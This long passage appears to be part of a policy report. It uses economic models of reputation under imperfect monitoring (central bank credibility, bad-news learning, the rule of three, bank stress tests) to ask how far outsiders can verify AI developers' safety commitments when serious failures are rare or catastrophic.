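| 10 periods | 0% | 11.3 |
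| For ever | 0% | 15.5 |

Two or three periods of distrust are about right. Anything longer adds little or no restraint, since the bank is already keeping inflation near zero, but it makes every false alarm more harmful. Permanent distrust is worse here than a single period of distrust, even though it supports a better promise.

False alarms also weaken the promise itself. If a bank can lose its reputation through bad luck, that reputation is worth less to it, and honesty does less to protect it. When people notice only one breach in ten, the threat of permanent distrust can support a promise of 0.53% if there are no false alarms, but only a weaker promise of 5.3% if there is a false alarm in one of every twenty honest periods. If false alarms are as common as true ones, the threat can't support any promise.

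A better case for severity comes from Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who refined Green and Porter's model in 1986 by letting the firms choose which outcomes to punish as well as how hard. Pearce (1992), quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly is usually less efficient, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. In the last column of the threshold table, for example, inflation above 4% is about four times as likely under a cheating bank as under an honest one, but inflation above 8% is 49 times as likely. A severe punishment reserved for extreme outcomes therefore falls on the innocent much less often, relative to the guilty.

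Extreme outcomes can help outsiders tell a broken promise from bad luck if they occur often enough and everyone survives them. Prices vary widely and often enough to meet these conditions, but with AI, the outcome that would settle the question might be the catastrophe the promise was meant to prevent.

### How a patient decision-maker still gains

So far, reputation has meant an expectation that collapses after a bad outcome. If it instead means a belief about what the decision-maker is like, the results under noise are more encouraging, at least at first.

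The standard example is again Mailath and Samuelson's firm, which chooses high or low effort and meets a new customer each period. Say the firm earns 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort when the customer orders the customised product. When the customer buys the standard product, the firm earns 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. Future customers see only whether each product turned out well, which happens 90% of the time with high effort and 50% with low effort.

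If customers know that the firm is an ordinary profit-seeker, it can earn at most 1.75 on average, however patient it is. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) gives the formula for this limit. The firm loses the missing 0.25 because customers must sometimes hold a bad product against it even when it did its best, or it would have no reason to try. If high effort produced good results only 80% of the time, the firm could earn at most 1.33.

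If there is also a small chance that the firm is one of the few that always make the effort, a sufficiently patient firm earns close to 2 in every equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Levine (1992) proved in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*. The firm can copy the committed firm, as it could without noise, and customers who expect poor work but keep getting good products can stay wrong for only a limited number of periods. The result also removes much of Rogoff's worry about how people would settle on the good outcome, because the bad outcomes are no longer equilibria.

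The proof requires that outsiders can infer what the firm is doing from the pattern of observed outcomes. One defective product may be bad luck, but a 50% failure rate across a thousand products is not. A central bank's record grows by twelve inflation figures a year, so the public can gradually learn from it even if each figure is noisy.

### Why the gain does not last for ever

A proof by Cripps and colleagues seems to contradict this. Under imperfect monitoring, a decision-maker cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would not choose in a one-off encounter. For example, a firm's customers eventually learn that it is an ordinary profit-seeker, and both sides then behave as if the customers had always known.

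This happens because a single bad result does little harm to a good reputation. Suppose customers are 50% sure that the firm is committed, and expect an ordinary firm to slack. One bad product lowers their confidence to about 17%. If they are 99% sure, the same bad product lowers it only to about 95%, since they put it down to chance. A firm this trusted slacks occasionally because each lapse barely harms its reputation. Customers cannot see the individual lapses, but together these produce more bad results than a committed firm would have, and customers eventually notice the difference.

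Customers' confidence in the firm cannot settle at an intermediate level. If it did, further bad results would not change it, and the firm would have no reason to make the effort. The firm would slack off, its results would get worse, and confidence would start to fall again. Confidence can't erode this way if outsiders see everything, because a single lapse would expose the firm, as a single period of high inflation exposes Barro's uncommitted policymaker.

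The two theorems are compatible because they measure different things. Fudenberg and Levine hold the customers' initial beliefs fixed and ask what the firm earns on average, from the first period, as it becomes more and more patient. Cripps and colleagues hold the firm's patience fixed too, and ask what eventually happens to its reputation. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the periods after the 500th together carry less than 1% of the weight in the firm's average payoff. Its reputation can therefore be worth nearly as much as full commitment today, even though it is certain to disappear eventually.

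The firm may not care about that day, but later customers will. Cripps and colleagues mention a social planner who cares about "all short-run players, even those in the distant future" as one reason to study the long run. The planner's view seems more relevant to AI safety than the firm's. The public could be least protected when it trusts a developer most, because a developer that has earned a good reputation through years of real care could then begin to erode it through lapses too small to detect, without ever deciding to abandon its standards.

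Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps outsiders unsure who the decision-maker is. If a firm's management may change without customers noticing, they can never be sure that good service will continue. They therefore always learn something from a bad result, and the firm must keep proving itself. This gives outsiders a reason to keep scrutinising a decision-maker even after a long record of good behaviour. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) develops the idea.

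### When the audience does not know how to read the evidence

Customers in Fudenberg and Levine's model are unsure what the firm is like, but they know exactly how often high effort leads to a good product. When recent work relaxes the assumption that they know this rate, the favorable result about reputation becomes much more fragile.

In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) changes the example slightly. High effort really produces a good product 90% of the time, but customers believe that a truly committed firm would manage a little more, say 91%, which no firm can achieve. Over time, even the most careful firm's record fits customers' idea of an ordinary firm better than their idea of a committed one, so they never credit it with commitment. The highest average that a patient firm can earn falls back to 1.75, and Vong proves that this happens however small the customers'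 mistake is. One of the paper's illustrations is a central bank whose low inflation people attribute to favourable conditions instead of discipline.

The theorem is about firms with almost unlimited patience, which gives even a tiny error enough time to determine the outcome, so it probably overstates the danger over a few years. But nobody knows how often a careful AI developer should expect its models to misbehave. An observer who expects a truly committed developer to have no incidents makes roughly the mistake that Vong describes.

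The audience may also be unsure whether the signal means anything. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, use the example of "eco-friendly" labels, some of which certify strict standards while others are worthless. A shopper who sees a label on every product cannot tell a clean firm with a strict label from a dirty firm with a worthless one. Seeing more labels does not help, and even a patient firm can be stuck with a reputation far below what it deserves. In Deb and Ishii's model, a firm can avoid this if shoppers think it might be the kind that regularly acts solely to show how reliable the signal is. The firm has to repeat these demonstrations, because doing them only at the start is generally not enough.

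*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) comes closest to Canzoneri's problem. In its model, outsiders see all of the decision-maker's actions but not the private information behind them. One example is a country that wants a reputation for fighting only when attacked. Others can see that it fights half the time, but not whether it was attacked on those occasions, so a country that fights at random half the time would have the same record.

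Luo and Wolitzky find that reputation can still work if the action is relatively more attractive in the circumstances that are supposed to call for it. If fighting costs a country less after a real attack than at other times, a country that is going to fight half the time will prefer to do so when attacked. Others who see that it fights as often as it should can then infer that it fights when it should. If fighting costs more after a real attack, and others think the country is unlikely to be committed, reputation gives it almost nothing.

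Canzoneri's central bank seems to pass this test. It has the most reason to expand the money supply when demand for money is rising, so if the public can hold it to a suitable pattern of money growth over several years, it has little reason to expand at other times. An AI developer may well fail the test. Suppose a developer wants to be known for delaying dangerous models, and outsiders can see how often it delays but not its models' test results. If the most dangerous models are also the most capable, they would probably earn the most, so delaying them would lose the developer the most money. The developer would do better to delay a few unremarkable models and release the dangerous one on time, since outsiders would see the same number of delays.

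### How much freedom to leave someone who knows more

One could forbid the policymaker to use the private information that makes promises so hard to judge. Oh and Garfinkel's constant growth rule does this, but it also ignores forecasts that may be good. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, ask how much freedom is best. In their model, the central bank privately learns something about the economy in each period that makes higher or lower inflation desirable. It is also tempted to create more inflation than people expect. If it has full discretion, it will keep claiming that conditions call for a stimulus. Removing all discretion would prevent this, but the bank could then not respond when a stimulus is really needed.

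Canzoneri had conjectured that the best arrangement would be complicated, because the bank gets new private information in every period. Athey and colleagues find that it is a simple cap on inflation, which does not depend on the bank's past claims. The bank may choose any rate below the cap without explaining itself, but it may never exceed the cap, whatever private information it claims to have. A bank that wanted to cheat would not choose low inflation, so the cap rules out only high rates, where outsiders cannot tell an honest reason from a dishonest one.

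In the paper's main example, U measures the strength of the temptation. Suppose the bank's private information can move the least harmful inflation rate anywhere from four points below normal to four points above, with every value equally likely. The paper's equations give the following caps, measured from the normal rate. This report calculated the figures, which do not appear in the paper.

| Temptation (U) | Best cap on inflation | How often the cap restrains the bank |
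|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | Never |
| 1 | 1.3 points above normal | 37% of the time |
| 2 | 0.8 points above normal | 62% |
| 3 | 0.4 points above normal | 82% |
| 4 or more | The normal rate | Always |

The bank should have less freedom as the temptation grows, and none beyond a certain point. Its private information is still valuable then, but nobody can trust it to use that information well.

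Under the best policy, the public also does not use distrust to punish the bank. The public could allow high inflation now and then distrust the bank for a period, so that the bank would choose high inflation only when it had good reason. But distrust harms the public as well as the bank. Athey and colleagues prove that under fairly standard assumptions about the bank's information, this harm outweighs the benefit of the threat. They also give examples where the assumptions fail and the threat is worth having.

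That part of the result depends on the bank wanting what the public wants, apart from the temptation. AI developers have their own interests, and a fine or a lost contract can hurt a developer much more than it hurts the public. The argument against penalties is therefore weaker for developers, but the argument for narrowing their freedom as the temptation grows still seems to apply.

The cap works because outsiders need to know only whether inflation went over the limit, not what the bank forecast. In the model they can always tell, because the bank sets inflation directly and everyone observes it. Kehoe's practical advice, in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, relies on the same fact. He thinks the Fed should announce numerical targets and explain itself to Congress whenever it misses them by more than a stated amount.

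Athey and colleagues also consider the case where people later get some evidence of what the bank knew when it acted. They cite Christopher Sleet, who found that if the evidence is precise enough, it is worth rewarding or punishing the bank according to whether its account fits the evidence, much as Green and Porter's cartel responds to prices. If the evidence is very noisy, the bank should not act on its private information at all. A developer whose full test results later became public would be in the first position, while one that publishes only its own summary is closer to the second. A limit on how dangerous its models may be would not restrain such a developer as a cap restrains a central bank, because outsiders could not see when it had exceeded the limit.

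## What happens when only rare failures carry information

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's test results may still learn something when one of its models causes serious harm. But serious harm is rare, so in most years they can judge the developer only by the absence of a failure. Economists call learning about quality only from failures "bad-news learning". How much it encourages a firm to take care depends on how often careless firms fail and how much people trusted the firm to begin with.

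### A firm whose past care still counts

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, modelled a firm whose product is either good, and worth 1 a year to customers, or bad, and worth nothing. Quality stays the same until a shock makes the product obsolete. Shocks arrive at random, λ times a year on average. The replacement is good if the firm is investing in quality when the shock arrives, and bad otherwise. Investing costs c a year.

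Customers don't see the firm's investment or the product's quality. The firm's reputation, x, is the probability customers assign to the product being good, and it is also the price they pay. If they think there is a 70% chance that the product is good, the firm earns 0.7 a year.

High quality therefore adds nothing to today's revenue, and is valuable only because it changes what customers find out later. Let G be the value of all the firm's future profits if its product is now good, and B their value if it is bad. The firm invests whenever

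c < λ(G − B).

AI safety resembles this in some ways. A developer that builds good testing tools and hires careful staff will probably still benefit from them next year, but a new generation of models can make its old safeguards useless.

### Why good news and bad news have opposite effects

Suppose first that customers learn only from breakthroughs, which occur at random for good products and never for bad ones. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's examples include a successful biotech trial and an actor's Oscar. A breakthrough raises the firm's reputation to 100%, which is a large gain for a firm at 20% and a small one for a firm at 95%. Firms that customers doubt therefore invest, while trusted firms stop investing until their reputation has fallen far enough to make it worthwhile again. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) studies a later version of this case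 and finds that a firm that produces no breakthroughs loses revenue and eventually leaves the market.

Suppose customers learn about quality only from failures, such as exploding computer batteries, a borrower's default or a malpractice suit against a doctor. Only bad products fail, on average μ times a year, so a single failure cuts the firm's reputation to zero. High quality protects against that loss, and the protection is worth most to firms with a lot of reputation to lose, so trusted firms invest in quality.

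A firm that customers already distrust has little to insure, so it may stop trying. Customers expect this, and trust it even less. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this trap a "shirk-hole". Their formula for how reputation changes while no failure occurs shows why it is hard to leave:

change in x per year = λ(η − x) + μx(1 − x)

Here η is 1 if customers believe the firm is investing and 0 if they believe it is not. The first term is the effect of that belief, and the second is the effect of having no failures. If, for example, a shock arrives once a year on average, a bad product fails once in fifty years, and reputation stands at 50%, then the absence of failures raises reputation by about half a percentage point a year. The belief about investment moves reputation about a hundred times as fast, upward if customers believe the firm is investing and downward if they don't.

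When failures are this rare, trust depends mostly on what people assume, and their assumptions can be self-fulfilling. If customers believe that a firm invests in safety, its reputation rises, and it invests to protect that reputation. If they believe it doesn't invest, it has less reason to do so and stops. When shocks are at least as frequent as a bad firm's failures, any reputation within a range can be the cutoff between firms that invest and firms that don't. Rogoff worried about this coordination problem.

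There is some evidence of firms giving up. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2009 study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave. That fits the model, although a seller whose business was already failing for another reason would show the same pattern.

### How often failures must occur

Even a fully trusted firm will not invest unless bad products fail often enough. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's condition, with r as the annual interest rate, is

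λμ(1 − c) / [r(r + λ + μ)] > c.

The left side is the value of investing for a firm with a perfect reputation. It combines the rate at which shocks give investment a chance to matter, the probability that a failure would expose a bad product before the next shock replaced it, and the future profits the firm would lose. The table applies the condition with one shock a year and a 10% interest rate. The numbers are again only illustrative.

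| How often a bad product fails | Most that a fully trusted firm will spend on quality, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 83% |
| Once in 10 years | 45% |
| Once in 50 years | 15% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.9% |

In every row, quality would be worth its cost to the firm and its customers together as long as it cost no more than 91% of revenue. Rare failures therefore weaken a promise in much the same way as a low chance of detection does. Impatience makes this worse. At an interest rate of 30%, a firm whose bad products fail once in fifty years will spend at most 5% of revenue on quality.

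The result also holds only if a failure proves that the product was bad. If good products sometimes fail too, a highly trusted firm can get away with slacking a little, as in Cripps and colleagues' proof. One failure then need not ruin a firm. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn describe a reputable firm that is in the "hot-seat" after a failure and works hard because another would ruin it, but a firm that fails repeatedly gives up.

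Finally, the loss of trust has to last. If customers also see breakthroughs, and these arrive more often than failures, the firm can hope to recover from a failure and has less reason to avoid one. If quality also changes quickly enough, no firm invests in it at all, so better information makes products worse. In the model, breakthroughs are at least evidence of quality. But an AI developer that could win back customers after an accident by releasing a more capable system would not have to show that it had become any safer.

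### What ten clean years are worth

This example uses invented failure rates to show how much an outsider's trust should grow while nothing goes wrong. A careful developer has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and a careless one has a 2% chance. The outsider initially thinks a particular developer is equally likely to be careful or careless.

Ten years then pass without a failure. A careful developer gets through ten years 99% of the time and a careless one 82% of the time, so the clean record is only slightly better evidence for one than for the other. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the developer is careful becomes

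0.99 / (0.99 + 0.82), or about 55%.

If the developer instead fails in the first year, the chance falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.02), or about 5%. The outsider would then need to see about 156 years without another failure to return to 50%.

An outsider learns about a central bank much faster. In the earlier example, inflation averages 2% if the bank is honest and 5% if it cheats, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The outsider again starts with a 50% belief that the bank is honest.

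| Number of years or readings | Chance that the developer is careful, after that many failure-free years | Chance that the bank is honest, after that many independent readings averaging 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 76% |
| 3 | 51% | 97% |
| 10 | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Inflation changes slowly, so consecutive monthly figures are not independent, and three independent readings might take a few years to collect. A developer would need about 176 failure-free years to reach the same 97% confidence. The bank can also recover from a bad reading. Inflation of 5% lowers the outsider's confidence from 50% to about 24%, but a reading of 2% next time brings it back to 50%.

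After ten years without a major failure, people's opinions of the developer have barely changed. Someone who was 90% confident in it is now 92% confident, and someone who was 10% confident is now 12% confident. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. Outsiders could learn more from smaller incidents, which happen more often, if they heard about them.

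### Three thousand years without a failure

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a clean record without choosing a starting belief. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability in each trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback trace the rule to papers from 1981 and 1983 in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and describe it as very accurate when n is large.

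*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives a short derivation. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The rule comes up often in medicine. In one case from *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a hospital moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nothing has gone wrong, but the risk could still be as high as 3% per patient, which a hospital might well consider too high. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 paper written especially for surgeons, warns against assuming a technique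 is safe just because they have seen no failures.

Showing that a developer's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 failure-free developer-years (one developer-year is one developer operating for one year). Ten developers would need about 300 years. If all ten went a decade without a serious failure, their combined 100 developer-years would show only that the rate was below about 3% a year, so they could all still be careless by the standard of the earlier example.

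Counting conversations with a model instead of years does not lower the bound on the yearly risk of disaster. A developer can easily have a billion conversations in a year, and if none of them leads to disaster, the risk per conversation is below about three in a billion. At a billion conversations a year, that still allows about three disasters a year, the same bound the rule gives for a single year without a disaster.

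Pooling developers' records also has problems. The rule assumes that trials are independent and equally risky, but developers copy one another's methods, so their safeguards may all share the same flaw. Each developer also keeps replacing its models with more capable ones, so a clean record with last year's model may be poor evidence about this year's.

### When buyers never find out

Atkeson, Ordoñez and Hellwig (2014), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, studied a market in which new firms can pay for an investment that makes their output high-quality. The investment is worth its cost, but buyers cannot observe it. In the extreme case where buyers never learn which firms invested, none invest, for the same reason as Cabral's one-off seller, and the market shuts down. Economists call this a lemons problem. If buyers do learn over time, a good reputation becomes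 worth having and some new firms invest.

Atkeson and colleagues then show that a simple regulation can strengthen reputation. In their model, when firms sell at current market prices, a tax on entering the market always increases the incentive to invest, and society gains despite the tax's effects on prices and total production.

In a simplified version, firms keep entering until a newcomer that doesn't invest only just recovers the cost of entry. If that cost is 10 and a firm that invests earns 15, because buyers gradually recognise its quality, investing is worth at most 5. With an entry tax of 10, fewer firms enter and prices rise until a firm that doesn't invest earns 20 and one that does earns 30. Investing is now worth up to 10, even though the regulator hasn't inspected any products.

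The tax multiplies the incentive created by what buyers learn, so it adds little when they learn little. If investing raised a firm's earnings by only 1%, the same tax would increase the reward from 0.1 to 0.2. Entering frontier AI is also very expensive already, so developers may have much of this incentive without a tax. The model also assumes that poor quality harms only the buyers, which isn't true of AI.

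### When the first failure is the last

In all these models, somebody survives the failure and reacts to it. Barro and Gordon's central bank, for example, cheats in one period and loses the public's trust in the next. But suppose the failure that would expose a careless AI developer is a catastrophe that kills most people or leaves them unable to act against whoever caused it. Until then, careful and careless developers would all have clean records. Afterwards, customers could not leave and governments could not tighten the rules, so the threat to withdraw trust would be empty.

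A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, which gives it a reason to be careful. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's condition gives an idea of how strong that reason is. A trusted firm loses all its future profits after an ordinary failure, because its customers leave, and after a catastrophe, because it has no customers left. Since the loss is the same, the firm will spend up to 15% of its revenue to prevent either one if carelessness leads to a failure once in fifty years.

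But the restraint comes from self-interest. A developer that fears for its own survival would be just as careful if nobody were watching and it had promised nothing, so its reputation doesn't affect how careful it is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back partly for this reason.

Self-interest is a poor substitute for reputation here because the developer counts only its own losses. When a laptop battery explodes, the manufacturer may lose more in future sales than the victim lost in the fire, so reputation can make it more careful than the harm alone would justify. The damage from a catastrophe would far exceed any company's profits, but the greater damage doesn't increase the profits the company has at stake. Its managers would presumably also fear for their own lives and families, which adds to their incentive to be careful but still leaves out the harm to nearly everyone else.

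The effect of self-interest also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. A company that sincerely believes its model is safe has no selfish reason to be cautious, even if most outside experts disagree. If the company cares about its reputation, sceptical outsiders can penalise it for being overconfident and ignoring them.

Rivals weaken the incentive further. If a developer thinks its competitors have a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe whatever it does, it values its own future less. In the same example, the most it will spend on prevention then falls from 15% of revenue to about 8%.

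A developer's uncertainty about its own safety may have a similar effect. In a 2013 draft, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn considered firms that are close to going out of business. A firm that can see whether its investment has worked still has a strong incentive to invest, because success would save it. A firm that cannot tell has a much weaker incentive, since it may close before it finds out. An AI developer whose tests can miss dangerous behaviour resembles the second firm more. If it also believes that little time remains, it has less reason to invest in safeguards whose success it may never confirm.

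Reputation can still give developers that want to keep their customers a good reason to prevent failures that people survive and notice, such as data leaks. This protects people from a catastrophe only to the extent that the same precautions prevent both. If they don't, a developer could earn an excellent reputation by spending its safety budget on the failures its customers can see.

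## Financial stability, where central banks have no single number to meet

Besides controlling inflation, many central banks have to keep the financial system stable, so that bank failures and market panics don't cut off lending and payments. They succeed at this when no such disruption happens. The Bank of England has a 2% target for inflation. Its legal objective for financial stability is only to "protect and enhance" the stability of the UK system, as Kroszner (2025) explains in *The crucial role of financial stability in a central bank's policy strategy*. The arrangements for financial stability copy those for inflation, and the two committees in charge share a chair and several members.

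Financial stability is probably the closest existing parallel to AI safety. The same central bank, under the same governor, promises to control inflation, which the public can check every month, and to keep the financial system stable, which the public can hardly check at all.

### Why the second promise is harder to keep

In April 2026, Bailey argued that time inconsistency affects financial stability as well as inflation. A government that wants safe banks may still relax the rules to get more lending and growth, so it makes sense to give the decision to an independent central bank. But he thinks this delegation is a "less robust contract" than the one for inflation.

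One difficulty is that financial stability has too many elements to measure with one number, and it is hard to say where acceptable risk ends and instability begins. Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, illustrated what can follow with a story he told at a conference, which Qi (2026) reported in *转型中的央行* ("Central banks in transition"). In the story, some firefighters were playing cards at the station when their boss fired them for doing nothing, and then a fire broke out.

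Private interests also push harder on financial regulation than on interest rates. An interest rate affects almost everyone, while regulation works through many separate rules that cost particular firms money. Those firms lobby, most forcefully when a regulator tells one of them to do something it would not have chosen. Bailey points out that each rule may look dispensable by itself even though the whole set is essential, so a lobbyist can make a reasonable case against any single rule.

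The lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes, although quiet years are the best time to build defences. Bailey quotes the economist Hyman Minsky, who wrote that after a while even central bankers naturally come to believe that "a new era has arrived". When Bailey had used the passage before, someone asked him whether it was time to stop citing Minsky.

If serious failures are rare, ten years without one should barely change anyone's opinion, as calculated earlier. The people Minsky describes change their minds anyway, treating a clean record as much stronger evidence than it is.

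British regulators have recently faced this pressure. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said in 2024 that regulation since the 2008 crisis had gone "too far", and wrote to 17 regulators asking for ideas to make firms more competitive, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey: 'No trade-off' between financial stability and growth*. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the capital that banks need from 14% to 13%, the first cut since it set the benchmark in 2015, according to Risk.net's *BoE lowers capital benchmark for first time in a decade*. The Bank said it made the cut because risks in the banking sector had fallen. It may well be right, but outsiders would have seen the same cut if it had given in to pressure. Their position is similar to that of the critics in Canzoneri's model, who could not check the Fed's forecast.

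In September, Bailey said in *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026) that governments tend to "undercook" financial stability when no crisis is near. He added that some critics think central banks are too close to finance, while financial firms complain that regulation has gone too far. He conceded that criticism from both sides doesn't prove a central bank is right.

### An objective that someone can monitor

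In May, Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, drew a similar contrast in *Central Bank Independence* (2026). She calls the objectives of monetary policy "measurable" and those of financial stability "multiple and probabilistic". Success in financial stability is often counterfactual, because it consists of preventing crises that would otherwise have happened.

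She adds that inflation figures are published often enough for a central bank to explain its misses as they occur. Financial weaknesses, however, have a "long fuse", and the losses may surface years later, which gives a supervisor a reason to be lenient with a weak bank. This delay should weaken promises about stability, just as a slow public response weakens promises about inflation in Barro and Gordon's model.

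Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a legislature should set an objective "capable of being monitored" before it gives power to an independent agency. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his principles. Voters can't remove the agency's officials, so their representatives need another way to judge them. Tucker also requires that society be able to give officials the kind of esteem that ties them to their goal. Such esteem is close to what this report means by reputation, so it also depends on monitoring.

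Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, notes that bank supervisors traditionally insisted they could not publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators could not hold them to account until a bank had failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime.

One possible objective is a limit on how often society will accept a crisis like that of 2008, which Money and Banking mentions as a way to put a number on what the public wants. But nobody could use this limit to monitor an agency within a working lifetime. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a crisis to show that the risk was below 1% a year.

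Tucker proposes a standard of resilience. The financial system should be able to keep providing its core services through a shock of a given severity, and elected politicians should approve how much resilience to aim for. An outsider can then ask, before any such shock happens, whether the banks would survive it.

### What regulators measure instead

The oldest measure used in place of an outcome is capital, which is what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with £100 of loans and £90 of debts has £10 of capital, so it can lose £10 before the people it owes lose anything. A capital ratio divides capital by the bank's assets, which regulators often weight by risk.

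Capital ratios have a mixed record as warnings. Til Schuermann observes in a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) that neither of the two main US ratios signalled trouble in 2007. One treated a government bond and a property loan as equally risky, and the other depended on accurate risk weights.

That failure led regulators to rely more on stress tests, in which they imagine a severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. The 2026 US test covered 32 banks, according to Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026). Regulators checked whether each bank could keep its capital ratio above 4.5% through a global recession and a property slump. Banks with larger projected losses must hold more extra capital.

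The best evidence that stress tests can earn trust comes from the first big one, in 2009. Investors doubted that supervisors could tell healthy banks from fragile ones, because the existing ratios had not distinguished them. Supervisors published their methods and the results for each bank and each class of asset. Schuermann thinks this disclosure was one of the main reasons the test helped end the crisis. The US Treasury had also offered capital to tested banks that could not raise enough privately, so it is hard to know how much of the calm came from the disclosure.

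Later evidence is less dramatic. *Does the disclosure of stress test results affect market behaviour?* (Ponte Marques, Pancaro and colleagues, 2022) found that published results help markets distinguish between banks. A World Economic Forum article (2016) described mixed findings on whether the US tests still gave investors new information, and some commentators thought the tests had become predictable. Most central banks don't publish the results investors would need to compare banks. Of 44 that answered a survey reported in Central Banking's *Only 5% of central banks reveal individual bank stress-test results*, 35 published combined results, but only two published results for individual banks.

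Stress tests have also changed what banks do. By Schuermann's figures, US banks had $486 billion of common equity against about $10.1 trillion of assets at the end of 2006, or roughly 4.8%. By the end of 2024 the comparable share was about 8.9%. He credits stress tests more than any other reform for this increase, which lets banks absorb larger losses.

But a bank that knows the supervisor's models can rearrange its assets to lower its capital requirement without becoming safer. The Federal Reserve began publishing details of its models in 2019 and added their numerical estimates in 2025. It also published its proposed 2026 scenarios for comment for the first time, which banking associations welcomed as a gain in accountability, according to Mondo Visione's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency* (2025). Secrecy would make the stress test harder to game, but outsiders would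 have to trust the supervisor's judgement. Schuermann favours disclosure on the whole but accepts that there can be too much of it.

A stress test can also cover the wrong risk. In the Fed's main scenario for 2023, interest rates fell, as they usually do in a recession, while actual rates were rising steeply. In March of that year, Silicon Valley Bank and others failed after large losses on long-term securities, which lose value when rates rise. A scenario with falling rates could not have exposed that weakness. Schuermann recommends using at least three scenarios.

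### Why anyone should believe a capital ratio

A capital ratio helps indicate a bank's risk of failure because many banks have failed and researchers can study their accounts. For *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled balance sheets for about 37,000 US banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failing banks typically had mounting losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding. A bank in the worst 5% on both solvency and funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average.

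Their simple statistical models also predict failures well. Given one bank that is about to fail and one that isn't, the models rank the failing bank as riskier about 86% of the time in the years before deposit insurance, and 90–95% of the time in the modern data. Unlike the official ratios, which gave no warning in 2007, the models use several measures together and compare banks with one another. Verner acknowledged in American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags* that the models leave out the fall in the value of long-term assets when interest rates rise. Losses of this kind hurt banks in 2023.

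The history also lets us check expert judgement. Federal examiners used to sort a failed bank's assets into good, doubtful and worthless. *Bank Failures* (2026), a later review by the same authors, reports that a dollar of assets rated good eventually brought in 89 cents, a doubtful dollar 54 cents and a worthless one 8 cents. The examiners' judgements were therefore largely sound, and anyone can now check them against these results.

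The warning signs were in public accounts, often for years, yet Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors and supervisors were both slow to react, which is discouraging for the theory of reputation. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to watch their bank, but depositors were also slow to react before insurance existed, when a failure could cost them a good part of their savings.

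### Bailey's remedy and the replies to it

Bailey proposes giving central banks one overarching objective, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect its real value, meaning what a pound can buy. Financial stability policy would protect its nominal value, so that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in another. He rejects the extremes of ignoring the difference between the two jobs and trying to make them identical, but he also wants more than a clearer explanation of how they differ.

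Keeping deposits at their full value is an easier goal to explain than financial stability, and a breach would be obvious, because some depositors would get back less than they put in. But it is a seriously flawed measure to monitor, because deposits usually keep their full value even in an unsound bank until the day it fails. Even then the government may step in, and Bailey himself says that it is very hard in practice not to protect uninsured deposits. Deposits could therefore keep their full value while the banks grew weaker, and even through a failure that cost taxpayers a great deal.

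Bailey also acknowledges that much of finance now happens outside banks, and that stable money may not be enough to keep essential financial services running. He says the idea "needs to have its tyres kicked".

The published replies to Bailey have mostly tried to extend his argument. In OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey's rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, accepts the single objective. He would strengthen it by treating central bank money as a kind of public equity instead of a debt, so that protecting the money's integrity becomes one task. That might give independence a firmer foundation, but the public still wouldn't know whether the task is going well.

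Benjamin (2026), in *It's all about the role of money*, applies a similar idea to Bank of England policy. Banks create money and hedge funds don't, so Benjamin argues that banks need strict rules about their own resilience, while regulators should deal with hedge funds mainly through rules for the markets they use. He accepts that the framework gives no "mechanical answers". It seems more useful for deciding what a central bank is responsible for than for judging its success. Tucker proposed almost the same two-part mission in 2018, but he added a standard of resilience, which is the part that outsiders could monitor.

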